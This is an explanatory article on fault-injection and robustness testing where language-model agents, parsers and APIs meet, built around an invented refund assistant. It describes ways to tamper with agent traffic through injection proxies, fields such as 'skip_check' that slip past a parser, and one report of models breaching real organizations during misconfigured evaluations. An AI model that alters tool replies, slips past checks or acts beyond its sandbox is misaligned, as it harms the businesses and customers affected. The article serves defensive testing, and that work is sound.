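# Robustness testing where language models, agents and APIs connect

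## Where models, agents and APIs meet, and what testing there means

Robustness testing means deliberately giving software invalid, unexpected or missing input and observing whether it stays safe. Engineers have tested operating systems and web services this way for decades. The method now also applies to software built around a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate text in response to input.

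A language model by itself only produces text. To look up an order or move money, it needs a parser, which turns its text into a command, and APIs (application programming interfaces), which are sets of requests that other programs accept. An agent is a model that uses such tools in a loop, choosing each step based on the last result. An integration boundary is any point where one of these components hands data or control to another. Different teams, often at different companies, write the two sides of a boundary, and each side's code relies on assumptions about the other that perhaps nobody has checked.

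### One refund, followed from end to end

Take an invented case, a refund assistant at an online shop. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for her 48 dollars back. The model receives her message together with the shop's instructions and a list of the tools it may use. It asks for the order record first. The parser forwards that request to the order API, and the record returns as text in the model's input: one kettle, price 48 dollars, delivery nine days ago, no refund so far. The model then writes something like this:

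```
{"tool": "issue_refund", "order_id": "7731", "amount": 48.00}
```

That line is a tool call, structured text in which a model names a function and its arguments for other software to run. No money has moved yet. The parser checks the line, a fraud check compares the request with the customer's history and approves it, and the refund API issues the refund. The API's confirmation goes back to the model, which generates a message telling the customer that the money is on its way. In *ChaosLLM*, Iannillo describes the same loop for tool-calling agents in general, with software running the tools that the model selects and returning their outputs until the model makes no more tool calls.

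Small as it is, the request crosses eight boundaries.

| Boundary | What crosses it | What the receiving side relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to model | The complaint | The text is a request, not a new set of instructions |
| Model to parser | The tool call | The text has the right format and names a real function |
| Parser to order API | A lookup of order 7731 | This customer may see this order |
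| Order API to model | The order record | The record is complete, current and about the right order |
| Parser to fraud check | Customer, order and amount | The refund API will receive these same details |
| Fraud check to refund API | An approval | The check really ran |
| Refund API to model | A confirmation | "Accepted" means that the money has moved |
| Model to customer | The closing message | The message matches what happened |

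The right-hand column gives examples from each boundary's contract, which is everything one side may rely on from the other: format, meaning, errors, effects and authority. A schema, which is a machine-checkable description of the fields and types a message must have, covers only part of that contract. The parser can use it to reject a refund call that lacks an order number or has the word "forty-eight" where a number belongs. But if a call meant to refund $48 sends the number 48 to an API that counts in cents, it satisfies the schema and the customer receives 48 cents. The opposite mistake, sending 4,800 to an API that counts in dollars, also satisfies the schema.

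Many agents now use a common interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), to reach external tools. Iannillo calls it the de facto standard for tool calling and notes its explicit, strongly typed schemas. Strict types help catch missing fields but don't specify whether a number is in dollars or cents.

The fraud check is a guardrail, a separate component that screens a model's input, output or actions. It may be ordinary code or a second model, and either can break while the rest of the system works.

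Most of these boundaries also run across a network. An AWS engineering article divides a single request and reply into eight steps, each of which can fail separately. The client sends a request, the network delivers it, and the server validates it and updates its records; then the server sends a reply, the network delivers it, and the client validates it and updates its own records. When a processor fails inside one computer, the whole program stops, so nothing is left running to mishandle the error. With two computers, one can fail while the other keeps running. If the refund API pays but its reply is lost, the assistant's side registers only a timeout. AWS stresses that a timeout leaves the outcome unknown, so the money may or may not have moved.

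The number of tests grows accordingly. AWS gives the example of a simplified Pac-Man game whose board is on a separate server. The code contacts the board in four places, and each contact has five possible outcomes, so ten test scenarios become 200. The refund API probably also makes network requests to a payment company, and each of those requests repeats the eight steps.

### Loud faults, quiet faults and fallbacks

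A loud fault produces an error message or status code that the calling software can react to, such as "service unavailable" from the order API. A quiet fault returns a well-formed result that is wrong, partial or stale, with no error. For example, the record for order 7731 might come back promptly and in the correct format, but list the kettle at the wrong price of 84 dollars or omit a refund that the shop paid an hour ago.

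Iannillo sorts tool faults into four kinds: an unreachable tool, a slow one, one that hangs without answering, and one that gives a plausible wrong answer. A wrong answer is harder to notice than an unreachable tool, and a hang becomes an error only if the caller sets a time limit and stops waiting. To produce wrong answers, Iannillo's software either shifts a number by a small random amount or scrambles the whole result. Agents passed along the small shifts more often.

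Systems usually have some way of handling faults. One is a fallback, which is different behaviour that a system switches to when its normal path fails. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, give an example from Netflix, where a bookmark service stores where each viewer stopped watching. If that service fails, the video starts from the beginning, which is only a minor inconvenience for viewers.

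The fallback for the fraud check matters more. If the check times out, the assistant can fail open, letting the request through and paying the 48 dollars unscreened, or fail closed, stopping the request and holding the refund, perhaps for a member of staff, which annoys honest customers. Netflix's engineers judged the health of their system mainly by how many video streams users started each second. By the equivalent measure, refunds paid per hour, an assistant that fails open would look healthy even with no fraud check running.

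### Staying safe, succeeding and resisting attack

*Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) defines robustness as the degree to which a component functions correctly under exceptional inputs or stressful conditions. For the refund assistant, the correct response to a broken fraud check may be to pay nobody. The tests therefore check whether the system stays safe when it receives invalid or unexpected input. Safe here means roughly that no money moves without a real order, the right amount and a genuine approval, and that the customer is told the true result.

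Task success is a different quantity: the share of customers who end up with the correct refund, usually on days when everything works. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, keep the two apart. They put an agent through a set of tasks in clean runs, meaning runs with no injected fault, then repeat the tasks with faults such as timeouts and error responses, and compute

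fault robustness = min(accuracy with faults ÷ accuracy on clean runs, 1).

An assistant that handles 90 refunds in 100 correctly on clean runs and 72 with faults scores 0.8, the ratio of the two. A much worse assistant that handles 50 correctly in both conditions scores 1. The ratio is informative, but it is still based on completed tasks. If the test expects a refund, an assistant loses points for holding payment while the fraud check is down, but not for paying without the check. Rabanser and colleagues also score safety, by how often an agent breaks fixed constraints and how severe the harm is. They leave that score out of the overall average so that many good runs cannot hide a rare disaster. A test of the refund assistant needs both the ratio and the safety score.

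A red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, starts with a goal such as an unearned refund and searches for any input that achieves it, whereas a robustness tester starts with a fault, such as an order record with its last lines missing, and observes what follows. Rabanser and colleagues study only natural variation and incidental faults, and exclude attacks. Iannillo criticizes security research for concentrating on hostile prompts and leaving tool failures untested. The division between red teaming and robustness testing is convenient but somewhat artificial, because both can expose the same defect.

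### From line noise to chaos engineering

Engineers were already testing complex hardware with random inputs before fuzz testing, which feeds random characters to ordinary programs. The idea came from an accident described in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989). One of the three was working from home over a dial-up line when rain put stray characters into his commands, and those characters crashed standard programs. The University of Wisconsin–Madison dates the resulting class project to autumn 1988. *Foreword for Fuzz Testing Book* (Miller, 2008) reprints the assignment, which told students to build a generator of random characters, called a "fuzz" generator, and use it to break as many programs as they could. Miller and his co-workers tried 88 utility programs on seven versions of UNIX, and crashed or hung 24 to 33 percent of those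 they tested on each version.

Researchers in dependable computing, the study of systems that people must be able to rely on, chose their bad inputs more deliberately. They used fault injection, which means causing a chosen fault at a known point to observe how the system responds. Kropp and colleagues built Ballista, a tool that calls a function with combinations of valid and invalid values. For example, it might tell a function to write to a file that is open only for reading. They tested 233 operating-system functions on ten systems and found robustness problems in 42 to 63 percent of them, depending on the system. A function passed if it didn't crash or hang, so they didn't have to specify each function's correct behaviour. However, this meant Ballista could not detect silent failures, in which a function returns normally although it should have reported an error.

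Netflix ran the experiments on its live service. Its program Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines (software-defined computers that share physical hardware) during working hours, when engineers can respond. Later exercises made requests between services fail or simulated the loss of an entire Amazon region. Basiri and colleagues called the practice chaos engineering and structured it as a controlled trial. For example, engineers divide a small share of users into two groups, fail every request to the bookmark service for one group only, and compare how many streams each group starts. Basiri and colleagues cite a study that traced 92 percent of catastrophic system failures to incorrect handling of nonfatal errors. Basiri and Hochstein (2019) write in *Automating chaos experiments in production* that engineers build in timeouts, retries and fallbacks but find it hard to know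 whether these will work when part of the system malfunctions.

The transfer to language models is recent, and there is still little work on it. Iannillo's trials used five simple tasks. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) describes a doctoral project on systems of several cooperating models, due to finish in December 2028.

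### What language models change

Older methods depended on repeatable failures. The fuzz generator accepted a seed, a starting number that reproduces the same "random" characters, so a tester could reproduce any crash, and Ballista looked specifically for failures that recur. Failures are harder to reproduce with a language model because its output varies from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and, wherever the model allowed it, set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in word choice, to zero. Agents still solved a task on one run and failed it on the next. The remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers. A prompt that yields a malformed refund call on Monday may yield a valid one on Tuesday, so a single passed test is weak evidence that the connection between model and API is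 robust.

The change on the receiving side probably causes more trouble. Ordinary code that expects a number and finds an empty field will often stop with an error. A model processes an order record with no price as more text to continue from, and may well supply a price, perhaps the 48 dollars the customer mentioned in the complaint. In Iannillo's trials, on models now well out of date, most agents that could not reach a date tool proceeded as though the year were 2023. A refund assistant that did this could misjudge a 30-day return window. Neither failure crashes or hangs the system, so both would pass under Ballista's criterion.

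The same flexibility can help. If the order API renames "price" to "item_total", code that expects "price" breaks, but Rabanser and colleagues found that changes to names and data formats reduced most models' accuracy only slightly. So a tester cannot pass or fail the assistant just for carrying on, and has to compare what it did with what was true.

### When someone can cause the accident

The central claim to test is that an accidental failure becomes a security problem when someone can cause it at will. Miller, whose fuzz experiments include a small example of this, later called reliability "the foundation of security". In those experiments, random characters crashed csh, a UNIX program that reads typed commands, because its error routine treated part of the user's text as formatting instructions. The characters "%8f" called for a number eight characters wide, and there was no number to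 print. Once they understood this, Miller and colleagues wrote a string by hand that called for a width of 888,888,888, and most versions of csh hung, printing spaces. Anyone could then use the defect deliberately. Other crashes in the study came from an input routine that sets no limit on input length. The Internet worm, a self-spreading program, had entered computers through the same routine in 1988.

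The same could happen with the refund assistant. Suppose the order record sometimes arrives without a price and the model takes the figure from the complaint. If this happens only when the order database is overloaded, the shop pays a few incorrect refunds and loses a little money. But suppose a customer can cause it, for example by attaching a gift note so long that it pushes the price out of the record. She can then write any figure in her complaint, not just 48. Many failures cannot be exploited this way. An outage at the payment company stops all refunds, but a customer can neither cause it nor profit from it. Whether a failure can be exploited depends on who controls the trigger and what that person gains, which fault injection alone cannot establish. A tester who deletes the price inside the order API learns what happens when the price is missing, but not whether a customer could remove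 it.

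## Choosing what to test and injecting faults

Before injecting a fault, such as a missing price or a blocked API, a tester needs a list of the system's actual boundaries. Design documents often leave some out, such as an automatic retry inside a code library or a second model that shortens long records. Traces of real runs are a better starting point. A trace records one complete run and is divided into spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call, a tool call or a message between agents.

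*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that records traces and injects faults at the same points. The tester marks a few places in the existing code, runs a task once without faults, then switches on a fault rule and runs the task again. A span with an injected fault keeps its type and gains labels that name the fault and its rule, so the tester can compare the two runs span by span.

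A trace contains only the boundaries that somebody marked and that the recorded task crossed. If the refund assistant's fraud check runs only on refunds above 20 dollars, traces of smaller refunds won't include it. Recording varied tasks, including refused refunds, and comparing the spans with the system's network traffic help find missing boundaries.

### A contract for each boundary

The tester then writes a contract for each boundary, starting with format and meaning. Errors are the ways in which a failure appears to the other side. Effects are the lasting changes that a message causes, and authority is what the sender may ask for. For the refund assistant, the contracts might look like this:

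| Boundary | Format | Meaning | Errors | Effects | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer to model | Text up to a set length | A complaint about one order | An unreadable message leads to a question | None | May request a refund, may not change the shop's rules |
| Model to parser | One tool call | Amount in dollars, order from this conversation | The parser rejects a bad call and gives the reason | None until the parser forwards it | Listed tools only |
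| Parser to order API | An order number | The order under discussion | "Not found" differs from "unavailable" | None, read only | This customer's orders |
| Order API to model | Price, delivery date, past refunds | Complete and current | A failed lookup returns an error, never an empty record | None | Data only, no instructions |
| Parser to fraud check | Customer, order, amount | The same details that the refund API will receive | A timeout counts as no approval | A log entry | May ask for a decision, may not supply one |
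| Fraud check to refund API | An approval with order and amount | Valid for this refund alone | No approval, no payment | One payment, once | Only the fraud check may approve |
| Refund API to model | A status and a refund number | "Accepted" means queued, "paid" means that money moved | A timeout means that the outcome is unknown | None beyond the payment | May report on this refund only |
| Model to customer | Plain text | Matches the latest status | Admits that the refund did not go through | The customer relies on it | May promise only what the API confirmed |

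The tester gets a fault to inject by reversing the assumption in a cell. For example, the amount arrives in cents, a failed lookup returns an empty record, or one approval triggers two refunds. The tester writes down the safe outcome for each fault before running anything, because almost any fluent reply can look acceptable afterwards.

| Fault | Safe outcome | Result of a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
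| The order record arrives without a price | No refund until someone confirms the price | A payment of whatever the customer claimed |
| The fraud check times out | Hold the refund and tell the customer that it is pending | An unscreened payment |
| The refund API pays, but its reply is lost | Look up the refund's status before any new request | A second payment |
| The status is "accepted" and the payment later fails | Tell the customer that the shop has requested the refund | A false promise, which a later message can correct |

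There are soon more possible faults than the tester has time to test, so the tester ranks the boundaries by how much harm a wrong action does and whether anyone can undo it. One starting point is the scoring method of Rabanser and colleagues, who weight low-, medium- and high-severity violations at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, count only the worst violation in each task, and multiply the average severity by how often violations occur. In their tests on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which supports putting the refund API and its fraud check at the top. A failed order lookup changes nothing by itself, and the shop can correct a misleading message, but it may never recover money sent to a stranger's card.

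However, the weights are coarse. One high-severity violation counts as much as four minor ones, but most shops would consider an unauthorized payment worse than four clumsy messages. Testing every irreversible action, regardless of its score, is safer. The tester can also record who could cause each fault.

### Where the fault enters

Testers can inject faults in front of the model's API. AgentBreak does this as a proxy, a program that forwards traffic between two others. The tester installs it by changing the address to which the agent sends its model requests. AgentChaos works inside the agent's program, where it intercepts the model's replies in the library that handles web requests. Both tools can imitate faults at the model provider. AgentChaos can also cut a reply to 30 percent of its length or put outdated values into a tool call. However, a fault in model traffic can't make the order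 API return a wrong price, because that reply travels by another route.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) inject faults between the agent and its tools. Their MCP-Injector receives the agent's calls in place of the real tool server and connects to that server as a client. For each call, it reads the tool's name and arguments, chooses which fault to apply, if any, and logs the result. It can return an error, delay the reply, hang, or alter the real reply by changing characters, replacing words or converting a value to the wrong type. It works without changes to the agent or the tools, but it can't inject faults into tools that the agent reaches without MCP. Its replacements are also random, so they will rarely be as believable as 84.00 in place of 48.00. Iannillo and colleagues list renamed fields, cut-off replies and partly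 missing results among the content faults that it lacks.

A wrapper around one tool can inject more specific faults. ChaosLLM, Iannillo's earlier software, wraps the line of code that runs a tool and passes the real result through a function that the tester supplies. For the refund assistant, that function could swap two digits of the price or delete yesterday's refund from the result. *AgentCheck* (2026) also alters tool responses, and records each run so that a tester can change one response and compare the runs. But when a wrapper replaces the whole call with an error, the tool's own network code never runs, so the tester can't learn whether its timeouts and retries would have handled the fault or whether they contain defects.

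Proxies and wrappers usually alter each reply separately. If one changes the amount in an order record from 48 dollars to 84, the payment history still shows 48, and an assistant that requests both has a chance to notice. A real database error might put 84 in both. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes faults inside the server itself, where one setting stays on for a whole run and gives false answers everywhere. In its tests, an agent counts how many of 400 catalogue records meet two or three conditions, while the server drops the last condition, treats "and" as "or", or caps the total. Six fault types were used during design, and five more were added only after the method was final, which guards against a defence that works only on familiar faults. A shop can build switches for such faults into its own order API but not into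 the payment company's.

Testers can also inject faults into the model's output. Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing* documents a test kit for agents built with the Strands toolkit. The kit can replace the model's turn with a refusal or a blank, cut a structured answer short, add invented citations or insert a confident claim of success at the start. These faults test how the recipient handles bad output. If the tester injects "Your refund is complete" after a timeout, the result shows whether a later check catches the false claim, but not how often the model would make it on its own.

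The Strands kit corrupts only final messages, not tool calls, because, according to Strands Agents, a mangled live call would break the agent's loop rather than test its resilience. That seems too cautious for an assistant that moves money. A call for 480 dollars instead of 48 is still well formed and would not break the loop. AgentChaos does alter tool calls, so it is better suited to testing the boundary between model and parser, provided the refund API is a fake.

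The hooks on models and tools don't reach the refund assistant's fraud check, because the parser calls it, not the model. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark that injects faults at guardrails as well as at model calls, tool calls and links between agents. One of its ten fault types is guardrail bypass. To inject faults at the fraud check in a similar way, the shop would need a hook between the parser and the check.

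Injected errors and timeouts don't reproduce a lost reply if they prevent the tool from running. MCP-Injector replaces the call with an explicit error or a hang, and the timeout in the Strands kit cancels the call. The assistant receives the same signal as when the refund API has paid and its reply was lost, but no money has moved in the test, so a second request does no damage. To reproduce the dangerous case, the tester has to let a test copy of the API pay and then discard the confirmation.

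### Type, timing, duration and seeds

Changing a fault's intensity can change its type. Iannillo and colleagues set their delay at 30 seconds, half the connection's 60-second limit, so that it wouldn't become a timeout. They replaced about a third of the words to imitate wrong results, because completely garbled text usually fails to parse and causes an explicit error instead. Strands Agents suggests repeating a test while increasing the share of corrupted values from zero to 100 percent, to find out whether performance falls gradually or drops sharply at some level.

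Timing matters because a fault that costs nothing before a payment can cost 48 dollars after it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks. Each faulty trial contained a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or an altered value. The fault fired once, at the first suitable call whose step number was at least half the number of user turns, rounded down. With five turns, that is the second call or later. Because one turn can take several calls, the fault can fire before the middle of the task. The median fault fired at step 3, while the reference solutions had a median of 7 calls. For the refund assistant, tying the fault to an event is more useful, such as injecting it after the fraud check approves a refund and before the refund API pays it.

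How long a fault lasts determines what a good agent can achieve. AgentChaos offers four patterns: a single fault, a fault on every call, a fault on each call with 30 percent probability, and a burst that hits the first three calls. In Kraishan's trials, later calls worked normally, so the agent could recover by trying again. ChaosLLM's faults last for the whole run, so retrying doesn't help. Unless the agent has another way to do the task, the best it can do is report that it could not obtain the result. Recovery rates from the two designs therefore can't be compared directly.

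Strands Agents recommends starting with one faulty tool and adding others later, so that the tester knows which failure caused which behaviour. Its kit allows one fault per tool in each test case but can make several tools fail together. Testers still need to combine faults, because one component can hide another's mistake. If the order record has no price and the assistant requests 480 dollars, a working fraud check may stop the payment. The defect then becomes visible only when the fraud check is missing too.

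A fixed seed repeats the injector's random choices, but it doesn't make the agent repeatable. MCP-Injector's choices depend on both the seed and the agent's sequence of tool calls, so one extra lookup can move a later fault to a different call. A rule such as "fail the second call to the order API" is easier to reproduce. Kraishan could not seed the models at all, and two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. Without comparing clean runs, a tester would blame the injected fault for much of this ordinary variation.

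### Common faults and harmful faults

Many test programs draw faults at random from a mix meant to resemble production. Rabanser and colleagues use seven types of fault and start one on 20 percent of calls. In their published pseudocode, the injector then retries the call up to three times before the agent receives anything, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The chance that all three retries fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so a fault reaches the agent on 0.2 × 0.105 = 2.1 percent of calls.

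| Fault | Share of faults | Expected to reach the agent per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% | 6.3 |
| Server error (HTTP 500) | 25% | 5.3 |
| Too many requests (HTTP 429) | 20% | 4.2 |
| Network failure | 15% | 3.2 |
| Incomplete or truncated data | 5% | 1.1 |
| Malformed response | 3% | 0.6 |
| Empty response | 2% | 0.4 |

Most models scored near the maximum for fault robustness, and Rabanser and colleagues concluded that models handle genuine technical failures gracefully. But if the software works as the pseudocode does, the scores may be high because the agents rarely met a fault. Iannillo and colleagues used a much harsher design, in which most runs had a permanent fault from the first tool call. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Because they tested two open-weight models on different tasks from Rabanser and colleagues, comparing the studies can't establish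 which explanation is right, but it does show how much the fault settings can matter.

The mix also includes too few of the faults that seem most dangerous for a refund. Only about two calls in 1,000 give the agent incomplete, malformed or empty data, and none give it a plausible wrong price. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix on incident reports. They collected discussion threads from 1,774 public MCP projects, used a language model to classify 57,240 of the threads, and had two researchers check a sample of 117. Explicit errors made up 71.2 percent of their mix, wrong or wrongly typed content 19.1 percent, and delays and hangs 9.7 percent. Rabanser and colleagues assign 30 percent to timeouts alone.

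Neither set of shares measures how often faults occur in service. Developers tend to report failures that persist, which helps explain why 91.3 percent of the mined mix is permanent. Few people report a network fault that clears in a second, and wrong values go unreported when nobody notices them.

Even a perfectly realistic mix would be an inefficient way to look for harm. The expected harm from a fault is

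frequency × probability of an unsafe outcome × severity.

Suppose timeouts make up 30 percent of faults and cause a wrong refund 1 time in 100, while truncated order records make up 5 percent and cause a wrong refund 40 times in 100. Per 1,000 faults, timeouts cause 3 wrong refunds and truncated records cause 20. But a random sample of 100 faults would contain about 30 timeouts and only 5 truncated records. It is better to run each fault equally often, with extra runs for irreversible actions, and then weight the results by the real frequencies to estimate everyday risk.

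AgentChaos suits this plan because it lists its faults separately. Of its 65 configurations, 48 apply one of six fault types (error, timeout, empty, truncated, corrupted, wrong structure) to either the model's text or its tool calls, in one of the four duration patterns. Nine more vary the position of the fault, and eight are compound scenarios, such as an old reply replayed from a cache. According to the project's page, truncation reduced task success the most, while agents tended to detect server errors and timeouts and retry. This is further evidence against judging a fault by how common or dramatic it is.

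The page's wider claim that robustness rankings are identical across four underlying models doesn't match its own figures. On a coding benchmark, MapCoder, which passes work down a fixed pipeline, lost the most with every model, between 46 and 49 percentage points, but the order of the other systems varied by model. EvoMAC, which revises its work over several rounds, lost the least of four systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with each of the other three models. Most of the tests measured success at coding, mathematics or general knowledge, so they offer little guidance on how often a fault would lead to a harmful action.

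### Checking that the fault fired

A configured fault may never occur. Kraishan's missing-tool and renamed-parameter faults could each occur only when the agent called a particular tool from the task's reference solution. Agents often approached the task another way, so these faults occurred in only 71 and 74 percent of their trials. Timeouts and altered values, which could affect any tool, occurred in 99 and 97 percent. Kraishan excluded the trials in which no fault occurred, leaving 1,694 of 1,920.

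Counting unfired faults as successes can make an agent look robust. Suppose the tester sets the order API to fail in 100 runs, the fault fires in 74, and 70 runs end safely. If all 26 unaffected runs were safe, only 44 of the 74 affected runs (59 percent) were. Similarly, with ChaosLLM, OpenAI's o3 answered correctly in 9 of 15 runs in which a tool was set to hang, but Iannillo found that the agent had never called the blocked tool in those 9.

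Excluding runs in which no fault fired also changes the result. Of the 450 runs that Iannillo and colleagues made with faults switched on, 55 received none. In 29 of these the agent called no tool, and in 26 the injector selected an intermittent fault that never fired. Without those 55 runs, the fall in average score grows from 60 to 67 percent. They were not a random subset, as their matching clean runs scored lower than the other clean runs, 7.61 against 8.15. It therefore seems best to publish the fall in score both with and without such runs, along with the firing rate.

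The log also matters when faults persist. Permanent wrong-output faults made up 12.5 percent of that study's mix by weight but 28.9 percent of the faults that fired. Agents kept calling tools when the replies looked normal, so these runs collected more faults. Counting affected runs instead of individual faults avoids giving those runs extra weight.

Before collecting data, Kraishan ran a self-test on every task and confirmed that clean runs contained no faults, that each fault fired exactly once and no earlier than planned, and that altering a value changed neither its type nor the stored data. A proxy needs a further check because it may itself slow or disturb the system. Iannillo and colleagues compared runs without their proxy to runs in which it only forwarded messages, and found no significant difference in scores after correcting for multiple comparisons. They label injected replies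 so that testers can distinguish them from real faults in the logs. The tester should make sure that the model can't read these labels, because an agent that sees them is no longer facing an unexplained fault.

### Keeping tests away from real systems

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system. Netflix could experiment with bookmarks on its live service, but the refund assistant can pay strangers, so its tests need their own database, invented customers and a fake payment service. They also need passwords and keys that the real APIs reject, a block on outgoing connections except those on a short list, and a dummy inbox for messages to customers. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported in July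 2026. A tester can check the isolation by trying to reach the real payment service from the test system and confirming that the connection fails.

Runs must also be isolated from each other. A refund paid in one run would appear in the next run's order record, and the assistant would rightly refuse to pay again. ChaosLLM starts a new process for every run, and the shop would also need to restore the test database each time.

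An isolated test should keep the parser, retry settings and fraud check as they are in production, since it is testing those, and use fakes only at the outer edge. The Strands kit can simulate tools and inject faults on top of them, which gives repeatable replies without real services. But a simulated refund API behaves only as its designer expects. If it always returns "paid", the tests won't show how the assistant handles "accepted".

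The injector needs to stay out of the live system. Iannillo and colleagues warn that an attacker who already sits between an agent and its tools could use MCP-Injector's functions to forge errors or alter results. They ship it with faults off by default and recommend it only for staging environments, which are copies of a system kept for testing. Testers put a proxy like AgentBreak in place by changing one address. An outsider who can edit that address in the live refund assistant can receive every request meant for the model and write the replies.

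## Malformed model output and the code that reads it

In the refund assistant, the parser turns the model's text into a command. The model may write a defective tool call, or the parser may misread a correct one. A tester can check both cases by feeding the parser prepared text and connecting it to a fake refund API that records what the assistant would have paid.

### Six ways a tool call breaks

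| Defect | Sample | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off at the token limit | `{"tool": "issue_refund", "amount": 4` | Read the stop reason, then require a complete parse |
| Refusal where the parser expects JSON | `I can't process this request.` | Look for the refusal signal before parsing |
| Wrong type | `"amount": "48.00"` | Validate types without converting them |
| Invented tool or field | `"tool": "refund_customer"` or `"skip_check": true` | Compare names with the tools offered in this request, and reject unlisted fields |
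| Duplicate key | `"amount": 48, "amount": 4800` | Reject any object that repeats a key |
| Streamed fragment | `"amount": 48` arrives, then `0.00}` | Wait for the end of the message before acting |

These samples are in JSON, a text format with named fields inside braces. The caller sets a maximum number of tokens per reply, where a token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one. Models that write hidden reasoning first can reach this limit before they produce any visible text, so a cut-off reply may also be empty. Together AI's *Troubleshooting structured output generation* lists unterminated strings and repeated newline characters among the symptoms of cut-off JSON.

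Refusals are easy to miss because the request succeeds. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a refusal returns status code 200, the ordinary code for success, and its text may not match the schema. Only the stop reason field marks it as a refusal. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a separate refusal field for the same purpose. Code that checks only the status code will pass the refusal text to the parser.

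JSON Schema, the usual language for writing schemas, permits unlisted fields unless the schema forbids them. If the parser forwards an unlisted field such as `"skip_check": true` and a later component has a setting of that name, the model can change that setting even though nobody meant to allow it.

Defects in the output may also start before the model writes anything. vLLM is open-source software for running language models on one's own servers. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer used it to run Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model on a benchmark of 4,000 requests. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no schema errors, while the engineer's server produced only 218 valid calls. Two of the three causes were in the code that prepares the model's input. The server dropped a setting that marks where the model's turn begins, and it converted empty messages into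 lists, which then appeared in the prompt as stray text. Most of the lost calls produced no error because the model answered in prose instead, so the engineer noticed the problem only by comparing the results with those from Moonshot's service.

After repairs, about 1,000 calls passed and a little over 300 still failed. In some of the failures, the model called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but was not available in the current request. A parser that checks tool names against every tool the shop has ever defined would accept such a call.

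### Constrained decoding step by step

Several of these defects disappear if the model can't write them. Constrained decoding limits each token to those that the schema still allows. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set it out as a loop:

1. The software that enforces the schema, called the engine, reads the output so far and works out which tokens could come next in a valid document.
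2. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, as it would without a schema.
3. The engine removes the tokens that the schema forbids.
4. The software picks one of the remaining tokens and adds it to the output.
5. The loop repeats until the model picks the token that ends the reply.

If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and m(t) is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probability is

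p′(t) = p(t) × m(t) ÷ Σ p(u) × m(u),

where the sum runs over all tokens u. Removing the forbidden tokens scales up the others.

Suppose the order record has no price. After `"amount": `, the model assigns 70 percent probability to `null`, JSON's word for "no value", 24 percent to 48 and 6 percent to 84. The schema requires a number, so the engine removes `null` and rescales the other probabilities. The probability of 48 becomes 0.24 ÷ 0.30, or 80 percent, and that of 84 becomes 20 percent. The model's most likely output would have shown that the price was missing, but the schema forces a valid refund for a guessed amount. A schema that permits `null`, or offers a separate "cannot determine" result, allows the output to show that the amount is unknown.

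A formatting rule can change a value. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model is about to write "89,000", but the engine enforcing the format blocks the comma. The model then has to continue from an unfamiliar sequence and writes 890000.

Providers' guarantees also have exceptions. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* lists refusals and replies cut off at the token limit as exceptions. Anthropic's grammar, the compiled set of rules that restricts which tokens the model can produce, doesn't enforce minimum and maximum values. If the shop caps refunds at 500 dollars, it can't rely on the grammar to block a call for 4,800. Anthropic's helper software moves these limits into the field's description, and some helpers check them once the reply is complete. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee the capitalization of values from a fixed list, so "Damaged Item" may arrive where the schema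 has "Damaged item".

### Compliance is easier than correctness

How often the guarantee holds depends on the engine and the schema. Geng and colleagues tested six engines on thousands of real schemas. On schemas for function calls, a small model's output complied with the schema 90 percent of the time without an engine. On large schemas of 100 to 500 fields, it complied 13 percent of the time without an engine and 41 percent with Guidance, one of the best engines on that set. OpenAI's service accepted only 9 percent of the large schemas, but complied with all the ones it accepted.

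An engine can also enforce the wrong rules. In the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features, the engine XGrammar allowed forbidden output in 38 categories and Guidance in one. But Guidance rejected some schemas in 25 categories, and XGrammar in three. The Guidance project hosts the benchmark, and the engines have changed since January 2025, so a team would do better to run the test suite on the version it uses than to rely on the ranking.

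Models follow a schema more reliably than they fill it with correct values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from texts into a given schema. GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema in 99.97 percent of cases, but only 48.6 percent of its answers were right in every field. The best model got 83.0 percent of individual values right. The strict scoring overstates the errors somewhat. For example, it counts "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American". But wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between valid and correct answers. The company behind the benchmark also has its own model in the ranking. For one meeting transcript, a model gave a product's target age as "25 to 35" instead of 15 to 35, an error that schema validation would not catch.

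It is less clear whether enforcing a schema makes the values worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave small models the same problems twice, once asking for JSON in the prompt and once enforcing a schema. Singh and colleagues ran a similar comparison on three models, and Geng and colleagues ran one on a model with 8 billion parameters.

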